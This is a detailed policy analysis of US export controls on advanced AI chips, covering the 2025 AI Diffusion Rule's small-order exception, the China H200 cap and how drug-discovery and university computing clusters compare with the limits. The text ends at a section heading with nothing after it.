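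A cap also limits the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counted from the product's first commercial shipment. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, China could receive 300,000. By the arithmetic used earlier for GPT-6 Astra, that is roughly enough for a 90-day training run on the same scale. The cap sets no maximum for any single buyer, so only the review of the application could stop one company from taking most of the 300,000.

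BIS wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. A cap tied to American sales serves that aim fairly well, because it rises only when American buyers get more chips too. The cap does little to address the earlier concern that even small quantities could help the Chinese military. To address that concern, BIS now relies on the exporter's certifications and the buyer's screening of its own customers, which are hard to check once the chips are in China.

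A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China can now get a case-by-case review, but if it wants them for a subsidiary in Germany, officials presume denial. In 2023 they would have decided the German application case by case. Re-exports to China from third countries also face a presumption of denial, so the chips must ship from the United States to get the case-by-case review.

The policy gives small buyers no special treatment. A Chinese hospital that wants eight H200s needs the same certifications and laboratory test as a cloud company that wants 50,000. A seller has little reason to meet these requirements for an order of eight chips.

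### What survives in December 2026

NAC and ACA predate the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule's formal removal in November 2026 should leave both in place. In the summary of its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced no change to either exception or to the January policy on the H200. ACA would lose only the worldwide scope that the AI Diffusion Rule had given it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier licence requirements for the country groups these exceptions were written for.

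It is harder to tell whether NAC notifications still require the additional information, because BIS introduced that requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule and has removed most of the rule. The parts that Morrison Foerster lists as surviving include the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and an exception for manufacturing. This exception lets private companies outside Macau and Country Group D:5 receive chips to develop, produce or store such products, but not to train models. Even if the extra questions are no longer on the form, officials can still consider scale when they review a notification.

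## The 2025 exception for orders of up to about 1,700 chips

By January 2025, when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, deciding chip sales case by case had become slow and frustrating for both buyers and officials. The October 2023 controls had required licences for exports to countries including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), the Emirati technology company G42 got Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed equipment made by China's Huawei and took on Microsoft as a partner. American officials liked the result but could not repeat the process for every country. They wanted standard terms that buyers could read in advance, and they decided that small orders should not require a licence application.

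### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced data-centre chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some destinations. It did so most for 18 allies: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. A company located and headquartered in these countries could buy any number of chips without a licence if it signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent companies from elsewhere enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The exporter had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer's total reached 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

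For Macau and Country Group D:5, BIS changed nothing, so officials still presumed denial.

All other countries came under quantity limits. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that this middle group put Switzerland, India, Israel and Singapore together with Yemen. It also included Poland and the Baltic states, which are close American allies. CSIS suspected that the United States had reserved the top group for countries whose export controls closely matched its own. A buyer in the middle group could use the small-order exception, apply for an ordinary licence, or seek approval as a trusted data-centre operator.

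### Section 740.29, paragraph by paragraph

The exception takes up less than a page of the Federal Register. The text below follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025).

Paragraph (a) let exporters and re-exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year "directly to a single ultimate consignee". It did not cover transfers within a country. A university in Nairobi that had imported 100 H100s could not have used the exception to sell them to another university in the city, although the second university could have imported 100 of its own. BIS counted only chips that crossed a border, and it would have lost track of chips later transferred between local owners.

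Under the same paragraph, if one party owned the chips and another operated them, an owner headquartered in one of the 18 allied countries could count them against the operator's limit. For instance, a French company that installed its own servers for a Moroccan university could count the chips against the university's limit instead of its own.

The eligible goods, listed in paragraph (b), were the chips that need a regular licence and the computers and circuit boards containing them. Despite the words "Low Processing Performance", the paragraph set no upper limit on the power of a single chip, so a buyer could choose the fastest one on the market.

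Under paragraph (c), the exception applied everywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5. It also excluded any company headquartered in those places, or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips were going. Buyers in allied countries could use it too. This helped, for example, a German subsidiary of an Indian company, because its Indian parent disqualified it from the allies' own exception.

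Paragraph (d) added together everything that all exporters sent to the same consignee. There was no limit on the number of shipments or sellers. Paragraph (e) excluded the users and uses that BIS prohibits under Part 744 of its regulations, which covers weapons work and military intelligence, among other things.

Before shipping, the exporter had to obtain the certificate described in paragraph (f) from the buyer. The buyer acknowledged that the goods were being shipped under the exception, agreed not to pass them to a prohibited user or use, and certified that it had not already received 26,900,000 TPP under the exception that year. Someone authorised to sign for the buyer added their name, title and the date.

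Paragraph (g) required up to three emails to BIS:

- The exporter sent a copy of the certificate within 30 days after shipping.
- For a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, the exporter also had to notify BIS before shipping.
- The buyer wrote as soon as it received the delivery that used up its yearly limit.

BIS had no set period for objecting to any of these. An exporter using the exception for gaming cards in China had to wait 25 days while agencies reviewed the sale, but under this exception it could ship the chips as soon as it had sent the email.

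Paragraph (h) defined the ultimate consignee and the running total, which was the combined TPP of all the eligible items the consignee received during the year.

An exporter knew what it had sold to a buyer but had to rely on the buyer's word for what others had sold it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was only somewhat better placed to check. The certificate required a "general description" of the goods, but not the number of chips or a running total. BIS's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a notice on how to fill in export declarations, gave the exception its own code, so officials could have found the quantities leaving the United States. But those declarations do not cover shipments between two foreign countries, and many AI servers never pass through the United States.

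### The limits in chips

CSIS converted the yearly limit into chip counts for three generations of Nvidia hardware. The first row below applies the same per-chip values to the notice level.

| | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before shipping | 3,200,000 | 202 | 88 | 53 |
| Yearly limit | 26,900,000 | 1,699 | 742 | 449 |

The B200 succeeded the H100, and Nvidia sells its Blackwell Ultra chips together with ordinary processors under the name GB300. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, so the yearly limit was a little over six racks. A hospital that ordered a single rack would have exceeded the notice level, while an order of 25 servers with eight H100s each, 200 chips in all, would have stayed just below it.

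CSIS argued that the limit was less generous than it looked because it would allow fewer chips as performance improved. Assuming that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, it estimated that a buyer in 2027 would get the equivalent of only about 217 chips. The chip count is a poor guide to what the buyer loses, though. By the official measure, 449 GB300s have the same computing power as 1,699 H100s, but their actual performance depends on the number format. A GB300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, so a laboratory that trains in 8-bit numbers would get about a third less computing from a full allowance of GB300s than from one of H100s.

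The limit stayed fixed while the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing, so it shrank relative to the frontier. A hospital that wanted to screen drug molecules could do the same work as before, but a university group that wanted to study models like the newest commercial ones would have fallen further behind each year.

### Who counted as the buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the regulation with a preamble, and the two differ on the exception's most important term, "ultimate consignee". The preamble describes it as the entity that owns the chips, while paragraph (h) of the regulation describes it as the "ultimate parent entity" with ultimate ownership. The notice on export declarations instead put the limit at 26,900,000 TPP "per end user", which could mean, for example, the hospital department that runs the machines.

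A regulation has legal force and a preamble only helps to interpret it, so the version in paragraph (h) should prevail. It is also harder to evade, since under the preamble's version a company could get a new allowance by setting up a subsidiary. But it is awkward for public institutions. If a health ministry owns every public hospital in a country, a strict reading would make them share one allowance, while each private clinic would have its own.

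The preamble also ruled out sales through distributors, as did the notice on export declarations, but section 740.29 does not mention distributors. In that section, BIS required exporters to ship "directly" to the consignee, yet in paragraph (d) it expected that shipments might pass through several intermediate consignees. These provisions can be reconciled because a freight company that handles the goods on the way is an intermediate consignee, whereas a distributor buys and resells them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide for exporters, takes the strict view that the chips had to go straight to the final owner.

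This matters because small institutions often buy their computers from a local dealer. If the dealer imported the chips and then sold them to a hospital, the sale would be a transfer within the country, which the exception did not cover. The hospital would have had to find a seller willing to ship it a modest order from abroad. A large cloud company can arrange this far more easily than a provincial hospital, so the condition was hardest on the buyers the exception was supposed to help.

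The preamble also differs from the rule's text in smaller ways. According to the preamble, the buyer would certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, but under paragraph (f) it certified only that it had not yet reached the limit. A buyer that had received 26,000,000 TPP could therefore honestly sign the certificate for another 5,000,000, even though the sale would break paragraph (d). The preamble also required advance notice of shipments above 3,200,000 TPP, but paragraph (g) refers to shipments "with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000", which, read literally, would cover only a shipment of exactly that size.

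### A hospital group with two subsidiaries

Suppose that BIS had enforced the rule, and that a hospital group in Warsaw owns subsidiaries in Kraków and Bucharest. In October 2025, the Kraków subsidiary orders 1,000 H100s, or 15,832,000 TPP. The exporter obtains the certificate, notifies BIS because the shipment is above 3,200,000 TPP, and sends the chips. In December, the Bucharest subsidiary orders 800 H100s, or 12,665,600 TPP, from a different exporter.

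Under the regulation, both orders count against the parent company in Warsaw. Together they come to about 28.5 million TPP, which is over the limit. The first order leaves 11,068,000 TPP, enough for 699 chips. The Bucharest subsidiary can take those in December and the other 101 in January, or it can apply for a licence for the excess.

Under the preamble, each subsidiary has its own allowance as long as it owns its chips. Both orders are allowed, and the group can still order another 1,598 H100s before the end of the year.

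The count restarts on 1 January under either definition. If the group buys the maximum in December and again in January, it ends up with 3,398 H100s under the regulation and 6,796 under the preamble. This breaks no rule, because the exception limited annual purchases rather than total holdings.

The limit in paragraph (d) applies to exports made during the year, but the running total in paragraph (h) consists of chips received during the year, so a shipment that leaves on 29 December and arrives on 4 January could count towards either year. BIS would probably have settled such points in published answers to exporters' questions if the rule had lasted.

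### The official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security briefly justified the exception by calling the quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". It wanted sales unconnected with such models to continue unhindered, as long as it was notified. In its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the bureau called this the "low volume exception" and said that these orders would not count against any country's allocation.

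The White House said in a statement issued with the rule that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations "for clearly innocuous purposes". It gave no figures for the number or size of such orders.

Neither BIS nor the White House used drug discovery as an example when explaining the exception. BIS came closest elsewhere in the preamble, where it mentioned productivity in the pharmaceutical industry when discussing the benefits of advanced models in general. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported on the day of the announcement that the policy was meant to simplify purchases for "organizations such as medical institutions that are using GPUs". The H100 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit.

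The White House also called the exception an improvement on the existing arrangements, but whether it was one depended on the buyer's country. A Saudi university had needed a licence for any advanced data-centre chip since 2023, and CSIS said buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia would be among those to benefit. A Malaysian university had needed no licence, so the exception added a certificate requirement and a quantity limit, and might also require a new supplier.

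### A limit on quantity, whatever the purpose

A buyer did not have to do research or tell BIS what the chips were for. A bank, an advertising company or a start-up that trained language models could sign the same certificate as a cancer institute.

There is a good case for leaving purpose out. Exporters of fast computers in the 1990s had to judge what kind of customer was buying, and a quantity limit makes that unnecessary. BIS also avoids defining research, which is hard because a drug company's laboratory does research for profit and a university may rent its spare machines to local firms. If the quantity really is too small to train a frontier model, who has the chips makes little difference to the risk of someone training one.

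BIS was worried about more than frontier training, which weakens this argument. Its example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical or biological data, and such a model need not be large. The medical and research institutions that the White House considered innocuous include those with the data and expertise to build one. BIS's only safeguard against this risk was the buyer's promise to respect the prohibitions in Part 744.

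The certificate did not mention renting, either. Buyers in the 18 allied countries, which BIS trusted most, had to promise not to rent companies from elsewhere enough computing power to train the most advanced models. BIS presumably thought 1,700 chips were too few for renting to matter.

On balance, BIS was right not to make purpose a condition, because a dishonest buyer would have written "medical research". But it could still have asked buyers to state their intended use on the certificate, in a sentence that would have taken a minute to write. The answers would have shown officials whether universities and hospitals really were the main users, and would have given prosecutors a false statement to cite if the chips turned up somewhere else. BIS was already asking for more than this from exporters of much weaker chips to China.

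### Where 26,900,000 came from

BIS did not publish how it derived the figure, but officials seem to have started from round numbers of H100s and converted them into TPP. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,824, based on its 16-bit speed, so 1,700 of them come to 26,900,800. The rule's other limits are also close to round numbers of H100s. The 253,000,000 TPP limit for buyers in allied countries is about 16,000 H100s, and the first allocation for trusted data-centre operators, 633,000,000 TPP, is about 40,000.

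BIS did not publish its reasons for setting the limit at about 1,700 chips rather than 1,000 or 3,000. The White House's remark about the overwhelming majority of orders suggests that someone looked at how many chips customers usually bought and set the limit above most orders. Someone may also have calculated what 1,700 chips could train. Because BIS published no reasoning, people who later proposed lowering the limit had no official case to argue against.

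The Bureau of Industry and Security did explain how it set allocations for trusted data-centre operators. It studied how large a cluster was needed to train the largest models and how fast such clusters were likely to grow over three years. It then set the allocations "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

BIS did not publish the forecast, but we can work out most of it from the allocations. If the 100,000 H100s allowed at the end of 2025 were a year behind the frontier, BIS thought that a frontier run needed about 100,000 at the end of 2024. The 320,000 allowed in 2027 likewise imply a need for about 320,000 in 2026. A 90-day run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would take about 300,000, by the arithmetic used earlier. That makes the forecast look very accurate, but the estimate of Astra's compute is too uncertain for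 the match to be strong evidence.

These figures also help clarify what "well below" meant. An allowance of 1,700 H100s was 1.7 per cent of the number BIS apparently thought a frontier run needed when it wrote the rule.

### The larger limits

A buyer that wanted more than 1,700 chips could apply for a licence. If a hospital wanted 3,000, for example, officials would presume approval as long as the hospital's country had room in its allocation.

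| Step | TPP | H100s | What BIS counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | One consignee's purchases in a calendar year |
| Country allocation | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | All chips licensed to a country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Country allocation with assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | The same |
| Trusted operator, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | One company's chips in one country |
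| Trusted operator, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | The same |
| Trusted operator, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | The same |
| Trusted operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | The same |

Every country in the middle group had the same allocation, so Malta could import as much as India. Applicants had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would add up the licensed chips and publish the running total. Once a country had used its allocation, officials would refuse further applications. A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. BIS said the allocation would let buyers develop any model short of the frontier, but it published no calculation for this figure either.

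Trusted data-centre operators, which BIS called National Validated End Users, had separate allocations that did not count against the country's. In return, they had to meet detailed security standards, do without advanced Chinese chips, and report their inventory and customers to BIS twice a year. Applicants also had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. BIS set no comparable requirements for small buyers.

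Cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get a broader approval as Universal Validated End Users, which let them build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

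The larger limits applied to the number of chips in place, so chips that broke or left the country no longer counted. The small-order limit applied to each year's purchases, so a buyer that used its full allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have had about 5,100 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, none of which counted towards its country's limit of 50,000. BIS also set no limit on a country's total small orders.

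### The 10^26 line for model weights

The rule also set a threshold for finished models. Companies needed a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Officials would presume approval for exports to the allied countries and denial for exports elsewhere, but companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could store their models abroad without a licence if they met strict security conditions.

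BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities. It set the threshold at 10^26 because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no model had reached the threshold at the time. Perkins Coie said the threshold was roughly twice the training compute of the most advanced models.

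The threshold could rise without a new rule. Published models were exempt, and so was any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, however much compute its developer had used. A company could also add a limited amount of training to a published model without making the result subject to the control. The small-order exception had no similar way to raise its limit.

The chip limits and the weights threshold match less closely than they appear to. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take about four years and nine months to perform 10^26 operations. A country's 50,000 H100s would take about two months if they were all in one cluster, and a trusted operator's 100,000 would take one month.

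The small-order exception was the only limit for the middle group that kept a buyer far from 10^26 operations. The others were meant to keep buyers behind the frontier, which BIS expected to move well past that number. A small buyer could still train quite capable models, such as DeepSeek-V3, but could not train one above the threshold in any reasonable time.

The threshold is outdated. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within it, so a control at this level could have missed some of the best models in the world.

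### From publication to non-enforcement

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against it. Companies argued that the restrictions would drive most of the world to Chinese suppliers. The Biden administration answered that China could not yet export advanced chips in large numbers.

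The Trump administration never put the rule into practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, and the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent told companies to expect a replacement in its note *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS later confirmed that an older requirement still applied, under which companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were located. The Commerce Department denied reports that the Diffusion Rule might return, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

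BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. Until then, the small-order exception was of no use for sales to Malaysia, because BIS was not enforcing the licence requirement that the exception waived. Sales to Saudi Arabia, however, had required a licence since 2023, so an exporter with a small order from a Saudi hospital had to decide whether to rely on an exception in a rule that BIS no longer supported.

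## Drug-discovery and university clusters measured against the limit

The White House gave no figures for its claim that nearly all chip orders from universities, medical institutions and research organisations fell under the limit. Checking the claim means working out how much computing these organisations need and how many chips they buy.

### Docking and molecular simulation

Much of the computing in drug discovery does not involve AI models. A docking program, for example, fits a candidate molecule into a pocket on a protein in many positions and scores how well it might bind. Each molecule is a separate job, so a laboratory can spread the work over whatever machines it has. If a chip takes one second per molecule, 1,000 chips can screen a billion molecules in less than 12 days. By comparison, even a productive team can usually make and test only about 2,000 molecules per target per year,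 according to NVIDIA's *Now Live*, a post about a drug company's new cluster.

Molecular simulation is slower. The program calculates the forces between atoms, moves every atom a tiny step (about two millionths of a billionth of a second) and repeats. Following a protein for one microsecond takes 500 million steps. Each step depends on the last, so adding chips soon stops speeding up a single simulation, though researchers can run more simulations at once. Larger machines can still save a lot of time. *Molecular discovery speeds up at Texas A&M supercomputing* (Stevens, 2026) reports that molecular discovery on the university's supercomputers now takes a week instead of five months.

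TPP is a poor measure of a chip's value for this work, which mostly uses 32-bit numbers. The H100 does 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second and the newer Blackwell Ultra about 80 trillion, but Blackwell Ultra's TPP is almost four times as high because of its speed at 4 bits. A laboratory that used its allowance on 449 GB300s would have had less than a third of the simulation speed of one that bought 1,699 H100s. At 64 bits, which some chemistry calculations need, a Blackwell Ultra is more than 20 times slower than an H100.

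Gaming cards suit these laboratories better. Nvidia's RTX 4090 does about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The AI Diffusion Rule let exporters send it almost anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5 under Licence Exception ACA, with no limit on quantity, so a group that did only docking and simulation hardly needed the small-order exception.

### Running and adapting biological models

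AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins, DNA and drug molecules fit together. For *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), researchers ran it repeatedly on several kinds of rented chip to see whether its predictions matched. Their main experiments took about 202 machine-hours and cost $249 at list prices. A further set on H100s cost $108.

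Running other biological models often takes a single chip. *Phage evolutionary relationships emerge from protein language model-based proteome representation* started from about 2.2 million viral proteins and ran ESM-2, a model with 3 billion weights, on one Nvidia A40. The A40 is too slow to have needed the exception. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* used one rented H100 to run the smaller version of Evo 2, a model of DNA, and one A100, the H100's predecessor, for a protein model. The team cut proteins of more than 1,000 amino acids into pieces because long ones sometimes exceeded the A100's memory. A second A100 would not have helped much unless the team had rewritten the program to split the work between the two chips.

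Fine-tuning also takes little compute when researchers leave most of a model unchanged. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes adjusting about 3 per cent of ESM-2's weights, using some 19,000 proteins and one H100 per run. In *Evolutionary profiles for protein fitness prediction*, training a small new component on top of two existing models took four H800s about five hours.

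### Training a large biological model

Training a model from scratch takes far more. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each item of training data. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights, and its developer, the Arc Institute in California, trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The same rule gives 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the first Evo model, which had 7 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion letters of DNA. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 on 256 A100s for about 20 days, which comes to roughly 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. EvolutionaryScale published its own figure for ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion weights. The last column of the table assumes 16-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation.

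| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,700 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Evo | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5 hours |
| AlphaFold 3 | 5.5 × 10^22 | 23 hours |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 18 days |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 38 days |

These times are optimistic. According to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*, training the first Evo took two weeks on 64 chips and another two weeks on 128. That is 2,688 chip-days, or about a day and a half on 1,700 chips rather than five hours. The real run had much lower utilisation or slower chips, and probably both.

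Even so, a buyer with a full allowance could have trained any of these models within a few months. Some developers have used more chips than the allowance permits, but mainly to save time. The Arc Institute used more than 2,000 H100s for Evo 2. *ScaleFold* (2024) describes training the previous version of AlphaFold from scratch in under ten hours, using 1,056 H100s for the first 5,000 steps and 2,080 for the rest. If the work divided evenly among the chips, 1,700 H100s would have needed about 12 hours, and a single eight-chip server about three and a half months.

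So the limit was high enough for any one of these projects. But a large drug company runs many projects at once, and a national computing centre serves thousands of researchers, so their clusters were more likely to exceed it.

### Six research clusters in TPP

Denmark has a typical university cluster and a much larger national one. GenomeDK, a research computing centre at Aarhus University, recently added eight H200s to its 16 weaker L40S chips. Gefion, the national AI supercomputer, started with 1,528 H100s, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which funded it. TOP500's *Gefion*, an entry in the list of the world's fastest computers, confirms they are the faster version of the H100. The operator has since added newer chips, and Danish Centre for AI Innovation's *An AI supercomputer for Innovation at scale* puts the total at more than 1,540.

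Drug companies have been competing to own the industry's most powerful machine (Pecci, 2026, *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry’s most-powerful supercomputer*). Eli Lilly's LillyPod in Indianapolis has 1,016 Blackwell Ultra chips. Roche (2026) announced 2,176 Blackwell chips for its own sites in the United States and Europe, bringing its total, including chips it uses through the cloud, to more than 3,500. In July, Bristol Myers Squibb followed with a second cluster of eight racks, each holding 72 of Nvidia's Rubin chips (Davison, 2026, *Pharma group BMS doubles down on AI for research*).

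Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, is the largest of the six. *A Research Infrastructure for science with extreme-scale data and computing needs*, published by CSCS, the centre that runs Alps, lists 10,752 Nvidia modules that each include an H100.

| Cluster | AI chips | TPP (millions) | Yearly allowances | Position under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenomeDK | 8 H200s, 16 L40Ss | 0.22 | 0.01 | Danish, so exempt |
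| Gefion at launch | 1,528 H100s | 24 | 0.9 | Danish, so exempt |
| LillyPod | 1,016 Blackwell Ultras | 54 | 2.0 | In the United States, so not an export |
| Bristol Myers Squibb's second cluster | 576 Rubins | At least 81 | 3.0 | American owner, so exempt in allied countries |
| Roche's own Blackwells | 2,176 Blackwells | 78 to 116 | 2.9 to 4.3 | Swiss owner, so not exempt outside the United States |
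| Alps | 10,752 H100s | 170 | 6.3 | Swiss, so not exempt |

Some of these conversions need assumptions. Nvidia gives LillyPod's speed as more than 9,000 petaflops, or 9 million trillion operations per second. This appears to be the advertised 8-bit speed, which BIS would halve. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits, so the TPP is 4.5 million × 3 × 4, or 54 million. Roche did not specify which Blackwell chip it had bought, so its range runs from the B200 to the version in LillyPod. The Rubin figure uses Nvidia's 8-bit speed of 17,500 trillion operations per second. Alps also has about 1,200 older Nvidia and AMD chips. Including them would bring its total to roughly 182 million TPP.

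Only the two Danish clusters would have fitted within one year's allowance, and they didn't need it because Denmark wasn't in the middle group. If it had been, Gefion would have come close to the limit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, would probably have counted as the ultimate parent of both that company and Gefion's operator, so the two could have imported only about 170 more H100s between them that year.

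None of the six clusters in the table belongs to a hospital or university in a poorer country, where the exception mattered most. Organisations announce their biggest machines, so the table has more large clusters than a random sample would.

### Chips in ordinary research groups

The best evidence for the White House's claim is how little hardware most research papers mention. The team that fine-tuned ESM-2 had a workstation with four H100s. The other groups described above used one to four chips at a time, some of them rented. Researchers from many groups share GenomeDK's 24 chips, and the centre could have bought a hundred more such clusters in a year without reaching the limit.

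These examples are not a survey, and a paper usually lists the chips used for one experiment, which may be a small part of what the university owns. But the gap is so wide that the conclusion probably holds for most academic groups, even if their universities have ten times as many chips as their papers mention.

The claim that the "overwhelming majority" of all orders were small is harder to confirm. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the whole rule would add 800 paperwork submissions. Exporters had to email a certificate for every shipment under the exception, so either officials expected at most a few hundred such shipments or they left the emails out of the estimate. Neither possibility suggests that they had good data on small orders.

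Even if the claim was right, it was about orders rather than chips. If 99 laboratories each order eight chips and a cloud company orders 50,000, then 99 per cent of the orders are small, but they account for less than 2 per cent of the chips. That would support the exception, since BIS could exempt most buyers and still control nearly all the computing power.

### Switzerland and the limit on its drug companies

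Switzerland, home to Roche and Novartis, two of the world's largest drug companies, was not among the 18 allies. The economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told a newspaper that the grouping was hard to understand, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. He asked whether the reason was security or a wish to slow Swiss development. The government hired an American law firm for half a million francs to lobby for access, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Switzerland fights to keep access to AI chips*.

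Alps was already running, so the rule would have mattered mainly when the machine needed replacing. Maria Grazia Giuffreda, an associate director at the centre, said it had enough chips for now but that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. Marcel Salathé, who helps run the AI centre at EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, was more worried about planning. His university was already considering how many chips it would need over the next five years, and he said it could not plan without knowing whether it would receive its orders.

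For Roche, the effect would have depended on where it installed its chips. Chips installed in the United States were not exports. Elsewhere, the whole group would have shared one allowance, enough for about 500 to 750 of its new Blackwells a year. Its German sites could not have used the allies' exception because their parent company is Swiss. The same probably applied to Chugai, Roche's majority-owned Japanese drug maker, although an independent Japanese competitor could have bought unlimited chips.

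CH++, a Swiss group that promotes science and technology, estimated that the country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 came to about 16,500 of the latest chips, and that the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60 per cent of them. That is about 165 chips per company per year, less than a third of a small-order allowance. Small orders did not count against the national allocation, so the average company on that list could have bought its chips without drawing on it. The estimate, as Swissinfo reports it, does not account for this exemption. Roche and a future Alps would still have needed a route other than small orders.

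### The industry's objections

In April 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry by revenue, asked the Trump administration to rethink the rule. It argued that the controls covered a wide range of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size", including older chips already used in gaming, education and agriculture. It rejected the official claim that the controls would not affect most AI technology.

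The complaint is accurate about which products needed a licence. Nvidia's L4, one of the chips in the AlphaFold 3 experiments, is a small data-centre card built on the same silicon as a mid-range gaming card. Its TPP is only about 1,940, but its performance density is high enough to bring it under the rule. The complaint is weaker as an objection to the rule's practical effect, because a buyer could have imported more than 13,000 L4s a year under the small-order exception, and ACA covered the gaming cards. The remaining paperwork could still deter a seller from filling a two-chip order.

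The association also considered the limit already outdated. Some members had seen the TPP of their products rise nearly fourfold in two years and expected it to keep doubling or tripling. Nvidia's chips support this, since the allowance would have covered only about 190 Rubins in 2026. The association argued that a fixed limit would increasingly interfere with ordinary sales to data centres that were not building frontier models.

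This objection is fair, but raising the limit in line with the TPP of new chips would protect laboratories that run simulations but would also give those that can use 4-bit numbers far more computing power than officials intended. A separate measure for 32- and 64-bit work would be more precise, but exporters would have to calculate two totals.

The association also objected that "ultimate consignee", which elsewhere in the regulations means the main party abroad that receives the goods, here meant the buyer's ultimate parent. It saw no need to exclude distributors, because a manufacturer has to know a data centre's intended use, network and power supply to provide the right equipment, and so usually knows the customer even when a distributor handles the sale. This argument is convincing for a rack that needs liquid cooling, but less so for a single server or a box of L4 cards, which a distributor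 can sell from stock to a customer the manufacturer has never heard of.

### The official answer for larger buyers

Officials said larger buyers could apply for a licence under their country's allocation or become trusted data-centre operators. The White House said the allocation of 50,000 chips per country would keep American technology available to healthcare providers, governments and local businesses.

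The Swiss figures make this answer look reasonable at first. Officials would have counted only chips exported after the rule took effect, so the existing Alps supercomputer would have used none of the allocation. A second machine of the same TPP would have used about 22 per cent. CH++ expected the largest companies to use another 60 per cent, which would still have left room for others. A machine like Alps also deserved some scrutiny, because its H100s could perform about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, a third of the threshold at which BIS controlled model weights.

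But applicants could not know how much of the allocation would be left when they needed it. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that a single large cloud company could use up a country's entire allocation, and that companies would apply early for more than they needed, partly to block competitors. The required purchase order would have discouraged purely speculative requests, but it would not have stopped a wealthy company from ordering first. Public universities buy slowly, often through tenders, so they would have been at a disadvantage.

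Trusted operators avoided the race but had to meet heavy security and reporting requirements, which CH++ thought many organisations would find difficult. Roche could probably have met them. A group of regional hospitals that needed 2,000 H100s would more likely have spread its order over two years and stayed within the exception.

### Biological models and the difficulty of a purpose test

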